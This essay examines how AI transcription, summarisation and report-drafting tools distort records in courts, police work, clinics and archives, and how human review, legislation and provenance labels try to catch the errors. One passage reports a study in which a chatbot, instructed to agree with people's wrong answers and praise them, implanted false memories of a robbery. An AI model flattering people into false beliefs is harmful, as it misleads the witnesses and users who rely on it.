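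The most informative recent study is *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026). It used conversations recorded in a quiet room, with about five minutes of speech from each of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. Each man wore a microphone around his neck, and the researchers removed the other person's speech. They transcribed the recordings with CrisperWhisper, the verbatim version of Whisper.

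Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most were substitutions, where the software wrote the wrong word or phrase, and most of these sounded similar to what the man had said. The majority changed the meaning. For example, "Do you listen to any sort of music or radio?" became "Do you listen to any sort of music already?" Many substitutions made no sense in context, which gives a reader a reason to check the audio.

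The software handled unclear speech worse. In 69 places, the researchers couldn't work out what the men had said. CrisperWhisper wrote words for 57 of those places and left out the other 12 without marking a gap.

The recordings were good, so a noisy courtroom would probably produce more errors. The researchers also made their reference transcript by correcting the software's own draft, so they may have missed some mistakes, although all three checked it. On the other hand, CrisperWhisper is less accurate than the leading system, for which Harrington and colleagues report error rates of 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech, depending on the recordings.

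Human reporters make mistakes too, as the Philadelphia study of African American English found. Courts need to know how software and certified reporters compare on the same difficult testimony, but these studies don't allow that comparison.

Some American legislators want more research before courts expand their use of AI. The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from March, would set up a task force on AI and the accuracy of court transcripts. Its appointed members would need expertise in court records or the technology behind them, and could not work for AI companies. The Minnesota Legislature's draft bill, *Human Oversight in Creation of Official Verbatim Court Records*, would instead directly regulate human oversight of the software.

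### Courts in England and Wales

Courts in England and Wales are already trying Justice Transcribe, an AI transcription tool that the Ministry of Justice built and the probation service also uses. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* describes a pilot in which the tool transcribes evidence, arguments and spoken decisions during a hearing, then turns them into structured case notes. The pilot aims to free judges from taking notes by hand.

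The ministry is also considering the tool for official transcripts of the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, where private contractors now produce them. The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to test AI for court transcripts* reports that a government study will examine whether Justice Transcribe can meet the required accuracy standards while cutting time and cost. Charlotte Schreurs, a survivor who campaigns for open justice, welcomed the plan because victims need transcripts to understand what people said in court and to move on. Katie Wheatley, a partner at the law firm Bindmans, told New Law Journal that faster and cheaper transcripts would help everyone with an interest in a case, "provided they are accurate", and that the research should explore how to verify their accuracy.

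Harrington and colleagues note that the ministry's regular figures for Justice Transcribe in probation include the number of meetings summarised and an estimate of the time saved, but no information about accuracy.

The courtroom pilot also needs its own accuracy test, even though a judge's notes aren't an official transcript. A judge may consult the notes when she writes her decision, weeks after hearing the witnesses. If the notes record a witness's guess as a fact, the mistake could affect the judgment, and the losing side may never have seen them.

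In Quebec, a transcript is admissible as evidence only if an official court reporter has certified it, according to *The State of Commercial Automatic French Legal Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), which tests three systems on French legal speech. Software can draft the transcript, but a court reporter must still certify it.

### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require some machine output offered in American federal courts to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The rule would apply when a party offers the output without an expert witness and an expert would normally testify about that kind of material.

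The proposed rule could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the judiciary's advisory committee on evidence voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. A year later the committee decided not to advance it. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026, and that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules on experts already cover complex computer analysis.

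Even if courts adopt Rule 707, it probably won't cover ordinary transcripts. The committee's example was an AI diagnosis offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor had missed something. Someone who types up a clear deposition isn't giving an expert opinion, so software that does the same job would fall outside the rule.

A bad recording, like the burglary tape that Bucholtz studied, is a harder case. If a prosecutor offered a software transcript of a passage that ordinary listeners couldn't make out, a judge might well treat it as expert opinion. The judge could also consult the recording, since Federal Rule of Evidence 1002 generally requires the original to prove what a recording contains.

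### AI summaries of depositions

A large lawsuit can involve dozens of depositions, each hundreds of pages long. Law firms have long paid junior staff to write digests that cite the page and line for each point. Language models now produce these digests in minutes.

The page references are an advantage over the asylum summaries, which had none, but they only help a lawyer who looks them up. Suppose the site manager's summary reads, "Admits Sam warned her about the ladder (42:7)." Her answer about Sam is on page 42, line 7, but it begins with "I think", which the summary leaves out. If a lawyer quotes the summary in court, the other side will probably point out the mistake. If the lawyer uses it only to advise a client to settle, nobody outside the firm may ever check it.

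A summary can also omit a correction. If the manager said on page 42 that Sam had warned her, then remembered on page 180 that the warning came the day after the accident, a summary organised by topic could keep the first answer and drop the second. And because changes under Rule 30(e) are listed separately, a lawyer who uploads only the transcript will get a summary of the witness's original answers, without the corrections. The simplest precaution is to upload both documents and check that the summary reflects every change.

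The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) tells lawyers to verify AI output to a degree that suits the task. It suggests, for example, that a lawyer who has tested a tool by hand on a smaller set of contracts may not need to check every contract the tool summarises. This makes sense for contracts, which contain similar clauses and were written to be clear, but it is riskier for depositions, where a hesitation in just one of them may decide the case. A firm that wants to rely on such a test should run it on depositions and count lost hedges and retractions as well as wrong facts.

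### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

A police report is the officer's testimony, and it usually includes other people's too. Prosecutors read it when they decide whether to charge someone, and judges may read it when they set bail. In most American criminal cases the defendant pleads guilty, so no jury hears the officer questioned about the report.

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and many police body cameras, released Draft One in 2024. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative with gaps for the officer to fill in. The officer then edits the draft and signs it.

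The model works from the audio, so it can't check what was said against the video. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" at a man who is lying still, the draft may record that the man resisted, which presents a disputed claim as fact. Background voices can also end up in the draft. Police in Heber City, Utah, reported that an AI draft had an officer turning into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. That error is obvious, but a threat from a television drama could easily be mistaken for something the suspect said.

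The draft may also affect what the officer remembers. She starts from a finished story and looks for mistakes, instead of having to recall the scene and decide what mattered before she writes. If she rereads the report before testifying a year later, she may sincerely remember details the software added.

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police in 2024 that it would not accept AI-assisted narratives for the time being. It described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene. The expected time savings are also uncertain. In a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, officers who used Draft One didn't finish their reports any faster, though the trial tested an early version and newer models may save more time.

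If a defence lawyer suspects that software supplied a phrase, they need to see the draft. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One didn't keep its original drafts. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

California passed a law, SB 524, three months later, and it took effect in January 2026. Police departments that use AI to write reports must now follow several rules:

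- The report has to disclose that AI wrote some or all of it, and name the program.
- The officer must sign to confirm that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
- The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- It must also keep a log of who used the AI and which recordings the draft came from.

Keeping the draft is the most useful of these requirements, because a defence lawyer can compare it with the recording and the report to work out whether a disputed phrase came from the suspect, the software or the officer. If the suspect says "I was probably doing fifty" on the recording, but the draft and the report both have "he admitted driving at 50 mph", the software introduced the mistake and the officer signed the report without correcting it.

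The law also provides that a draft doesn't count as the officer's own statement. This is fair, because the officer didn't write the draft and may have rejected half of it. The rule could make the draft harder to use to impeach her testimony, although a lawyer can still ask why she deleted a sentence that helped the defendant. A report that matches the first draft word for word is harder to interpret, because the software may have got everything right or the officer may have signed without reading it.

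## Whether human checking repairs the record

Almost every institution that uses these tools offers the reassurance that a person checks the text. Fox and colleagues point out that in clinics a doctor signs every note. In California a police officer signs the report, and British asylum officials must read the evidence as well as the summary.

In an experiment by Meers and colleagues, carers trusted a process much more when a social worker checked the AI's summary. With the check, carers who thought the process gave enough information for a fair decision outnumbered those who disagreed by 43 percentage points. Without it, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 14 points. But the carers had read that the social worker corrected the summary where necessary, so they were rating a check that was described to them as effective.

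For a check to work, the checker needs the recording or a good memory of the conversation, and enough time to compare it with the text. She then has to notice the error and correct it. The share of errors she repairs is

$$R = p_{\text{source}} \times p_{\text{time}} \times p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{correct}}$$

where each $p$ is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones did. If every step succeeds 90% of the time, $R = 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, and a third of the errors stay in the record. Institutions also rely on the checker being accountable. That repairs nothing directly, but a doctor who could be sued over a note has a reason to read it carefully.

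The checker may be the professional who signs the record, an independent reviewer with the audio, or the speaker. These checkers tend to fail at different steps.

### The professional who signs

A doctor can check an AI-drafted note against her memory of the appointment, but she may not read it straight away. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that in the pilot at the University of California, Davis, half the doctors' quality reviews took place more than 3.9 hours after the appointment, and a quarter took place more than 21 hours after it.

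A doctor is unlikely to replay the recordings, because twenty 15-minute appointments produce five hours of audio. Even editing the text is slow. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A large American study of scribes found that they saved 16 minutes per eight hours of appointments. A doctor who spent one extra minute on each of twenty notes would lose all of that time.

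Doctors in the Davis pilot changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. These percentages don't measure how carefully the doctors checked the drafts. The doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so many unedited notes may have needed no editing, and a doctor who rewrites most of a note may just dislike its style. An important correction can also be small, since restoring a missing "not" to a 300-word note changes about 0.3% of the words.

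British GPs report similarly varied habits. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 GPs who use AI scribes, 41% said they correct nearly every document and 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. Almost half said they find errors in 10% to 30% of documents, which doesn't include errors they miss.

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, measured what doctors miss by planting errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained significant errors. One had a typo in a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's dangerous complication of diabetes as a stomach bug.

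PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Ninety percent of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

Biro's team suspects that the doctors checked less carefully because most of the drafts were fine. If so, better software could make doctors more likely to miss each remaining error, but it would still be worth having. If faulty drafts fell from 20% to 2% and doctors missed nine in ten of them instead of two in three, the share of replies sent with an error would fall from about 13% to 1.8%.

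The study was small and simulated, and it tested medical judgement rather than memory. A doctor might do better with a note about a patient she has just met. She might also do worse, because the experiment provided the patient's written message for comparison, whereas she could consult a spoken conversation only by replaying a recording.

Clinicians often edit AI drafts or leave them unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafted replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them. But a drafted reply is easier to ignore than an AI scribe's draft, because a doctor can type a two-line reply herself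 but would have to write the whole note without the scribe's draft.

*For the record* reports the most encouraging result, that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many speech recognition errors are visible because they look odd on the page, as a garbled drug name does, but a missing remark leaves nothing odd for a reviewer to notice.

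### Why omissions are harder to notice

An invented allergy in a note prompts the doctor to ask herself whether the patient mentioned one. If the note leaves out weight loss that the patient did mention, she has to remember it without a prompt.

Language models also have difficulty noticing deletions, even when given both texts. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a test in which models compare an original document with an edited copy. The models were very good at finding insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions.

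The evidence is less clear on whether people are also worse at spotting omissions than false statements. Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in the planted-error study caught both about equally often, and conclude that the weakness may be peculiar to machines. That may be too optimistic for medical notes. The doctors in the study could find what a drafted reply had missed by rereading the patient's message, which is much easier than remembering what a patient said at an appointment that morning.

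Doctors may also overlook an omission because they would have left out the same thing. When Fox and colleagues compared British clinicians' own notes with the transcripts, 574 of the 1,030 discrepancies were missing facts. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two fail on different cases. Suppose software leaves an important remark out of 20% of notes, and doctors miss such remarks 20% of the time. If those failures are unrelated, 4% of notes still lack the remark after review. If doctors and software both ignore what patients say about their families, nearly all of the 20% could still lack it.

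One remedy is to give the checker a list of possible omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that does this for AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two doctors reviewed 250 of its suggestions, ten for each of 25 summaries. At least one doctor judged 141 of them (56.4%) to be clinically meaningful omissions, but both did so for only 71. The list saves a doctor from having to think of missing facts herself, but she still decides which ones matter, and a patient might well choose differently.

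### A reviewer with the recording

An independent reviewer can check the transcript against the recording instead of relying on memory. She can restore a missing "not", delete a sentence nobody spoke and put back an "I think" that the software dropped. When the recording is clear, this is the most reliable check, but it takes at least as long as the interview itself.

Tools that link each sentence of a summary to its moment in the recording make checking quicker. An official who reads "Police detained the applicant once" could click on the sentence and hear the woman explain why she didn't count the second visit. The South Korean social workers whose tool supplied citations found and corrected its errors. But if the software leaves a statement out of the summary, there is no link to it. To find such omissions, the reviewer would need a display of the parts of the recording that the summary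 didn't use.

The link should also lead to the recording, not just to the software's transcript. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compares six products and finds that none produced consistently error-free transcripts. If speech recognition wrote "did" for "didn't" and the summary repeats it, a checker who compares the summary only with the transcript will approve the mistake.

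### Hearing what the transcript suggests

Replaying the audio to check a transcript helps much less when the speech is unclear, because the transcript can change what a listener hears. Helen Fraser, who directs a research centre on language in forensic evidence at the University of Melbourne, has studied this effect using recordings from criminal cases.

In *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, Fraser (2018) played 76 people one minute of a very poor covert recording from a murder trial. The listeners first wrote down what they could make out. Almost everyone heard "money" at one point, but otherwise their transcripts differed widely. One person wrote "Adelaide bank account", a phrase Fraser had made up because it vaguely fitted some of the syllables.

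She then asked 37 of them to listen again for that phrase. Twenty-five said they definitely heard it, and the other 12 thought they did. The remaining 39 listened for "At the start we made a pact", an inaccurate line from the police transcript that had helped convict the defendant. None of the 76 had heard anything like it unprompted, but 11 of the 39 now heard it in the expected place. The made-up phrase also affected how people heard other passages. Before the suggestion, 3% heard the word "bank" in the first 15 seconds, compared with 37% of those who transcribed the recording again afterwards.

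David Bain made an emergency call in New Zealand to report finding his family murdered. A police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing on the call. Experts for both sides agreed that the officer was wrong, the court removed the passage, and the jury at Bain's retrial acquitted him.

In *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (2021), Fraser and Kinoshita played the call to 50 students. Nobody heard the officer's phrase unprompted. When the researchers suggested it, about half accepted it, most of them with confidence. At first, 19 students said they heard no words at all, but only seven still said so after one suggestion.

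Students were less likely to accept a more plausible transcript if they had already read the officer's version. When the researchers suggested "I can't breathe" first, 84% accepted it, compared with 68% of those who had read the officer's version first. Jurors who are given two competing transcripts and told to trust their ears may therefore struggle to judge between them reliably.

These experiments used human suggestions and exceptionally bad audio, so the effect on an ordinary interview should be much weaker. But speech recognition also produces words for noise and mumbling, as it did for most of the unclear passages in Harrington and colleagues' test. A reviewer who reads the draft while listening therefore sees suggested words in the passages where the audio is least useful for catching a mistake.

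A checker can reduce the risk by listening to unclear passages and writing down what she hears before she reads the draft. All 37 of Fraser's listeners located the made-up phrase when Fraser asked them to, but only 24 of the 30 who went on to transcribe the recording wrote it down. That is still a high proportion, so a passage that a fresh listener can't make out should probably stay marked as unclear.

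### When speakers check their own words

The speaker knows things that no recording contains, such as whether "I guess" expressed real doubt and which brother she meant. Oral historians rely on her review, and American deposition rules give her a limited right to make corrections. But she often doesn't notice that someone has changed her account.

The closest test is in *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2017). Across three experiments, 101 people watched a film of a man attacking a woman at a bus stop, then typed a statement. The researchers secretly altered up to four details in each statement and later asked the witness to reread it and answer questions about it.

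| Time before rereading | Changes noticed during the interview | Changes mentioned only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 74.4% | 14.6% |
| 48 hours | 75.0% | 13.0% |
| One month | 37.2% | 16.7% |

After a month, only 10% of participants noticed that their statements had been changed to say the victim's friends walked away with their bicycles instead of riding them. More than 97% of the altered details had been correct in the original statements, so poor memory of the film at the time of writing doesn't explain why they missed the changes.

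Some witnesses in the last column may have noticed an error and said nothing, but others may have guessed there was one only after a questionnaire hinted that the researchers had tampered with some statements. An asylum applicant facing an official could be even more reluctant to object.

How speakers check a transcript also affects how many errors they catch. Sagana and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers altered people's statements while transcribing them, then told them to look for mistakes. People who read the text aloud themselves caught 71.6% of the changes, while those who listened to the experimenter read it caught 15%. When an interviewer reads a statement back and the speaker confirms it, the confirmation may therefore be weak evidence that the record is accurate.

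Warnings may not help much either. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* studied witnesses who had picked a face from a line-up and then saw a different one presented as their choice. Warnings led them to notice the switch sooner, but not more often.

A missed change can also alter what the witness remembers. In *Memory blindness*, most participants failed to spot changes to their own reports of a crime, and their memories shifted to match the altered version. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, most participants justified something that had never happened when they were shown the altered version immediately after answering. A speaker who approves a faulty transcript may later repeat the error sincerely, and the transcript and the later account will seem to confirm each other.

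Chatbots can implant false details too. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent film of a robbery. Most of them then answered 25 questions, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera near where the robbers left their car, though they had arrived on foot. A generative chatbot, instructed to agree with people's answers, told those who said there was a camera that they were correct and praised their attention to detail.

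People who talked to this generative chatbot formed false memories on 36.4% of the misleading points, compared with 26.8% for people whose chatbot asked the same questions without giving feedback, 21.6% for those who took a written survey and 10.8% for a control group that had none of these. The agreement and praise therefore seem to have added about ten percentage points to the effect of the questions. A week later, the rate was almost unchanged in the generative chatbot group but had risen to 20.4% in the control group, narrowing the gap.

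This experiment is only indirect evidence about speakers who review AI-edited transcripts. It tested leading questions about a film, and the researchers told the chatbot to encourage wrong answers, whereas a cleanup tool doesn't question or praise anyone. A follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), is slightly closer. It had 180 people read an article and found that a misleading summary of it increased false memories, though a misleading chatbot increased them more. According to MIT Media Lab, the same group also found more false memories among people who saw AI-edited versions of images they had already viewed. The studies of altered statements are still better evidence because they concern people's own accounts. But none of them used AI-edited text, and a missing "I think" may be harder to notice than a changed hair colour.

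Using AI early can also help a witness. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) found that mock witnesses who gave a quick first account to a chatbot remembered more in a later interview with a person. What the system says to the witness, and when, seems to matter more than whether it is a chatbot.

### What a signature adds

Attestation is a named person's formal statement that a record is accurate. A patient or a defence lawyer then knows whom to question, which matters because nobody can cross-examine the software. But the signature doesn't show whether the signer compared every line with the recording or only glanced at the first paragraph.

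The Ada Lovelace Institute's study found that social workers accept full responsibility for the AI-written documents they sign, but differ widely on how reliable the tools are and what a "human in the loop" means. Guidance often just asks people to be careful. BMJ Future Health's *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) tells clinicians to stay vigilant, especially for missing details of patients' lives and plausible details the tool has inserted. Those are the right things to look for, but relying on vigilance did not work in the planted-error study.

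An attestation would be more useful if it described the check. "I listened to the whole recording" gives much stronger assurance than "I read the draft the next day." *Complementary Vulnerabilities* criticises guidance on medical AI for rarely explaining how to tell whether human oversight is working. A clinic could test its own oversight by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many its staff correct.

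### Matching the check to the error

None of these experiments gives the professional, the independent reviewer and the speaker the same faulty record, so any division of labour between them is partly inference. The evidence suggests something like this:

| Problem in the record | Best check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misheard words in clear speech | A reviewer with the audio | Takes at least as long as the recording |
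| Words written over noise or mumbling | A reviewer who listens before reading the draft | Some passages can't be settled |
| Dialect or hesitation removed | A reviewer with the audio who knows the dialect | The speaker must say what a hesitation meant |
| A plan recorded as done | The professional who made the plan, on the same day | She may relax if most drafts are good |
| A speaker's guess recorded as fact | The speaker, reading the text herself within days, with the audio available | She may miss it and later remember the guess as certain |
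| An omission | The speaker and the professional, each with a list of what the summary left out | Someone or something has to make the list |
| Bias across many summaries | A comparison of many records | Nobody can see it in a single record |

Most institutions rely on the professional's signature to check every part of the record. Signing takes little effort and is a reasonable check on her own plans and observations, but a poor one on what somebody else meant. A social worker may see nothing wrong with "experiences parental conflict", but the child could tell her that it leaves out hiding under the bed.

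## What archives keep, label and disclose

People who use archives often can't question the speaker again, as a social worker who doubts a note can usually question the family, because they read an interview decades after it took place. By then the speaker may be dead and the typist retired. They have to judge the text from what the archive kept and what its staff recorded about how it was made.

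### Authenticity, reliability, integrity and provenance

Archivists use the terms authenticity, reliability, integrity and provenance to describe what makes a record trustworthy. A record is authentic if its heading or catalogue entry correctly identifies it. It is reliable if it gives a full and accurate account of the facts. It has integrity if it is complete and nobody has altered it without permission. Its provenance is the documented history of where it came from, who or what changed it, and when.

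Suppose an archive runs the retired mill worker's interview through speech recognition, uses a language model to tidy the result, and files it as "Transcript". The file isn't authentic, because readers expect a transcript to contain the speaker's words and the model has rewritten some of them. Changing only the heading, to "AI-edited transcript", would fix this.

Reliability is harder to judge. Archivists assess older records by looking at who made them and how. A parish clerk who entered the baptisms every Sunday, for example, was well placed to get them right, and doing so was his job. To assess a machine transcript, a reader needs test results for the same software on similar recordings, or the name of someone who checked the transcript against the audio.

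Integrity is the easiest of the four to prove, but it is also easy to misunderstand. Many archives store a checksum with each file, a short code that changes if anybody alters even a comma. A matching checksum shows that the file hasn't changed since the archive saved it, but it will also match if the file already contained a sentence that Whisper invented.

### Why the recording and the transcript are separate records

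The recording of the mill worker is evidence of what she said and how she said it. The raw transcript shows what one program produced from the sound on a particular day. If she later corrects the transcript, her version shows what she wanted on the record. A historian may need all three, so an archive should keep each one with a record of its history.

An archive can't safely keep only the recording and make a new transcript whenever somebody wants one. In the 2023 tests, Whisper often invented different sentences when it transcribed the same audio in April and in May. If a biographer quotes a transcript and the archive then replaces it, nobody can tell whether the biographer misquoted it or the text changed.

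Keeping only the text is much worse. *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, an Associated Press report by Burke and Schellmann (2024), describes an AI scribe that the company Nabla based on Whisper. The tool erased the original audio for what Nabla called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". More than 30,000 clinicians had started using the tool, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million medical visits.

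Nabla said that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. But if they missed a serious error in one note in a thousand, 7,000 patients would have a false record and no recording to disprove it.

Still, the company had a serious reason for deleting the audio. Consultations are among the most private conversations people have, and the same report describes how Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, refused to let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with technology companies. A clinic could keep the recording securely until the patient has read the note and had time to object, then delete it. This wouldn't help a patient who discovers a mistake ten years later, but it would be better than deleting the audio immediately. Companies can change their practices, so a clinic should have the retention period written into its contract.

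Oral history archives have much less reason to delete recordings, because their speakers usually agreed to be recorded so that other people could hear them.

Texts made from other texts, such as abstracts of transcripts, raise a similar problem. *Building effective workflows for oral history projects*, published by the library cooperative OCLC, describes how Montana State University used Claude to write 200-word abstracts of interviews about trout and salmon. Errors in names and technical terms carried over from the transcripts to the abstracts. The interviewers' questions appeared only as captions on screen, so Claude didn't have them and sometimes inferred more about a speaker than the interview supported. Someone who has only the abstract can't tell which step introduced a mistake.

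### What professional bodies ask for

The Oral History Association doesn't appear to have adopted any rules specific to AI. Its principles date from October 2018, according to its *Guidelines for Social Justice Oral History Work* (2025), a supplement it adopted in 2022. It has mostly arranged discussions of AI, including an online symposium in 2024. The association's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI Transcription for Oral Historians* (2026) advertises a talk about privacy, informed consent, intellectual property and the recordings that software handles badly.

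The Oral History Association's general principles still apply when AI is used. They make everyone involved, including archivists and researchers, responsible for respecting the speaker's perspective, dignity, privacy and safety. This is a good reason to check an AI transcript, but it is too general to determine what an archivist should write at the top of one.

*AI preparedness guidelines for archivists* (Colavizza and Jaillant, 2026), published by the Archives and Records Association for British and Irish archivists, recommends that archives preserve original files and folder structures and give AI tools separate copies. It also recommends documenting what is missing from a digital collection and why. The guidelines say archivists should review everything the software produces and treat it as "non-authoritative suggestions", and that any system that answers questions about a collection should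 link clearly to the records.

The guidelines cover archives in general and have no rule about transcripts, so an archivist could follow all of them and still publish a reviewed AI transcript without mentioning that software produced it.

American federal institutions have published guidance on labels, at least for captions. Staff from the Library of Congress, the National Archives, the Smithsonian and other bodies wrote *Guidelines for Embedding Metadata in WebVTT Files* (2024) for FADGI, the agencies' joint initiative on digital standards. WebVTT is a common format for caption files. The guidelines, which FADGI has no power to enforce, strongly recommend recording seven details inside the file, including the exact recording it came from, who or what created it, and the date.

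The guidelines allow the creator to be software, but have no dedicated place for its version or settings, or for a reviewer's name. Institutions can add their own fields, and the sample entry includes "[quality control] true", which shows that there was some kind of check but not whether anyone listened to the recording.

### What a useful label contains

In November 2025, Mia Ridge of the British Library asked fellow specialists whether any standard existed for documenting automatic transcription. *Documenting AI-created/enhanced records in catalogues/metadata/displays?* (Ridge, 2026) reproduces one reply, from a colleague who knew of none.

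In 2025, a group of library and archive staff was drafting a standard for recording how a transcript was made. *Feedback requested* (King, 2025) listed what a user would want to know about a Whisper transcript: which model made it, with what settings, whether a person had corrected it, and according to what conventions. The group published its standard on 10 July 2026, after 18 months of drafting (King, 2026, *Transcript Provenance Metadata Elements, version 1.0*).

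An archive could label the mill worker's transcript like this:

| Detail | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Interview 114, digital copy of tape 2 |
| Tool and version | Whisper large-v3 |
| Date | 3 February 2026 |
| Settings | Language: English. Silence filter: on |
| Conventions | Clean verbatim, with the speaker's own grammar |
| Later changes | A language model added punctuation and paragraphs. The raw output is in file 114a |
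| Reviewer | J. Holt listened to the first 20 minutes and read the rest without the audio |
| Speaker's review | None so far |
| Known gaps | Machinery drowns out the speaker from 31:10 to 32:45 |

The settings can change the text a great deal. In the New Zealand test, for example, setting Whisper's language to English more than doubled its error rate.

Labels that record the version and date help staff decide what to redo. Montana State found that abstracts Claude wrote months apart differed significantly in quality. If a model is found to invent sentences where a recording is silent, an archive with good labels can find every transcript that model made. Ridge also suggests noting where a newer tool might make a big difference.

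The entry for the reviewer is probably the most useful to a reader, because it shows that nobody has checked anything after the first 20 minutes against the recording.

Labels needn't take much work. GWU Libraries' *Captions and Transcripts for Audiovisual Material* describes a script that runs Whisper and fills in the federal caption fields automatically. But software can't record what a reviewer did, and staff may be reluctant to admit they only skimmed the text.

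A label also has to stay with the words it describes. FADGI put its label inside the caption file because information about where captions came from had often been lost. But a historian who copies one sentence into a book doesn't copy the label with it, and a search engine that displays a single line may omit it too.

More detailed labels can help readers find the parts of a transcript that need checking. Ridge describes how Axiell, which makes cataloguing software for museums and archives, attaches a disclaimer to every keyword its AI adds, giving the keyword's source, the date and a confidence score (97.85% in the company's example). Archives could label each doubtful passage of a transcript in a similar way. However, the score is only the software's estimate, and speech recognition can give a high score to a name it got wrong.

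### The debate in the *Oral History Review*

The *Oral History Review*, the main American journal in the field, published a special section on AI in spring 2026. Its main essay is titled "Oral History Is Not Just Data", and the subtitle calls for "amplifying humanistic practices".

At the Oral History Association's 2024 AI symposium, former association president Mary Larson gave a talk on how a "contextualized interview" becomes "anonymous data", according to the *AI Symposium Program* (2024). Context would be lost, for instance, if a program reported that 41 of 200 mill workers mentioned dust but left out that one woman brought it up only after an hour, with an interviewer whose mother had worked at the next loom.

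Still, interviews are also data, and a remark about one flood is very hard to find in thousands of hours of unindexed tape. Douglas Boyd, who directs the oral history centre at the University of Kentucky, approaches AI with this problem in mind. He designed OHMS, a free system that synchronises an interview's text with the recording, so a reader can go from a sentence to the moment the speaker said it. According to the Oral History Association's *Author Interview* (2026), his response to the essay considers whether AI could make access to archived interviews more ethical, and treats access as valuable but ethically difficult.

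Boyd's newer system, SpeakEZ, transcribes interviews, labels the speakers and picks out themes, names and places. He made it a closed system so that nobody uses the interviews to train AI models. This protects speakers' privacy but doesn't make the transcripts more accurate. The University of Kentucky reports that SpeakEZ uses Whisper, which can invent sentences even when it runs on an archive's own computer.

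SpeakEZ also flags passages that might need attention before an interview becomes public. A proposal for a session at NCPH, an American association of public historians, lists defamation, racism and abuse among the things SpeakEZ looks for. A flag could stop an archive from publishing a false accusation against a neighbour. But a woman who describes the racism she suffered may have agreed to the interview so that she could talk about it, so an archivist should listen to the passage and not cut it just because it was flagged.

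*Roundtable Response 3* (Louwerse and Smith, 2026) draws on the experience of American archives to suggest that AI saves some work and moves some of it elsewhere. At Montana State, reading a transcript and writing an abstract took one to two hours, while reading the transcript and correcting an AI abstract took about 30 minutes. Over the collection's roughly 350 recordings, that would save between 175 and 525 hours. But the staff warned that AI may also shift work from one job to another in ways that aren't obvious at first.

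They also found that people who have never written abstracts may be unable to judge AI-written ones. If archives leave all the drafting to software, they may eventually have no staff who can check the drafts.

The Labor Archives of Washington, which has completed nearly 200 interviews with at most two full-time staff, has used AI transcription since 2018. Its head, Conor Casey, told the OCLC webinar that people still have to step in at nearly every stage, and that a professional transcriber can be faster for some projects. In Kentucky, volunteers made 400 indexes for a collection of Peace Corps interviews. Boyd values these indexers because they know the terms that former Peace Corps volunteers use, which trained archivists may not. An archive that replaced them with software would lose this knowledge.

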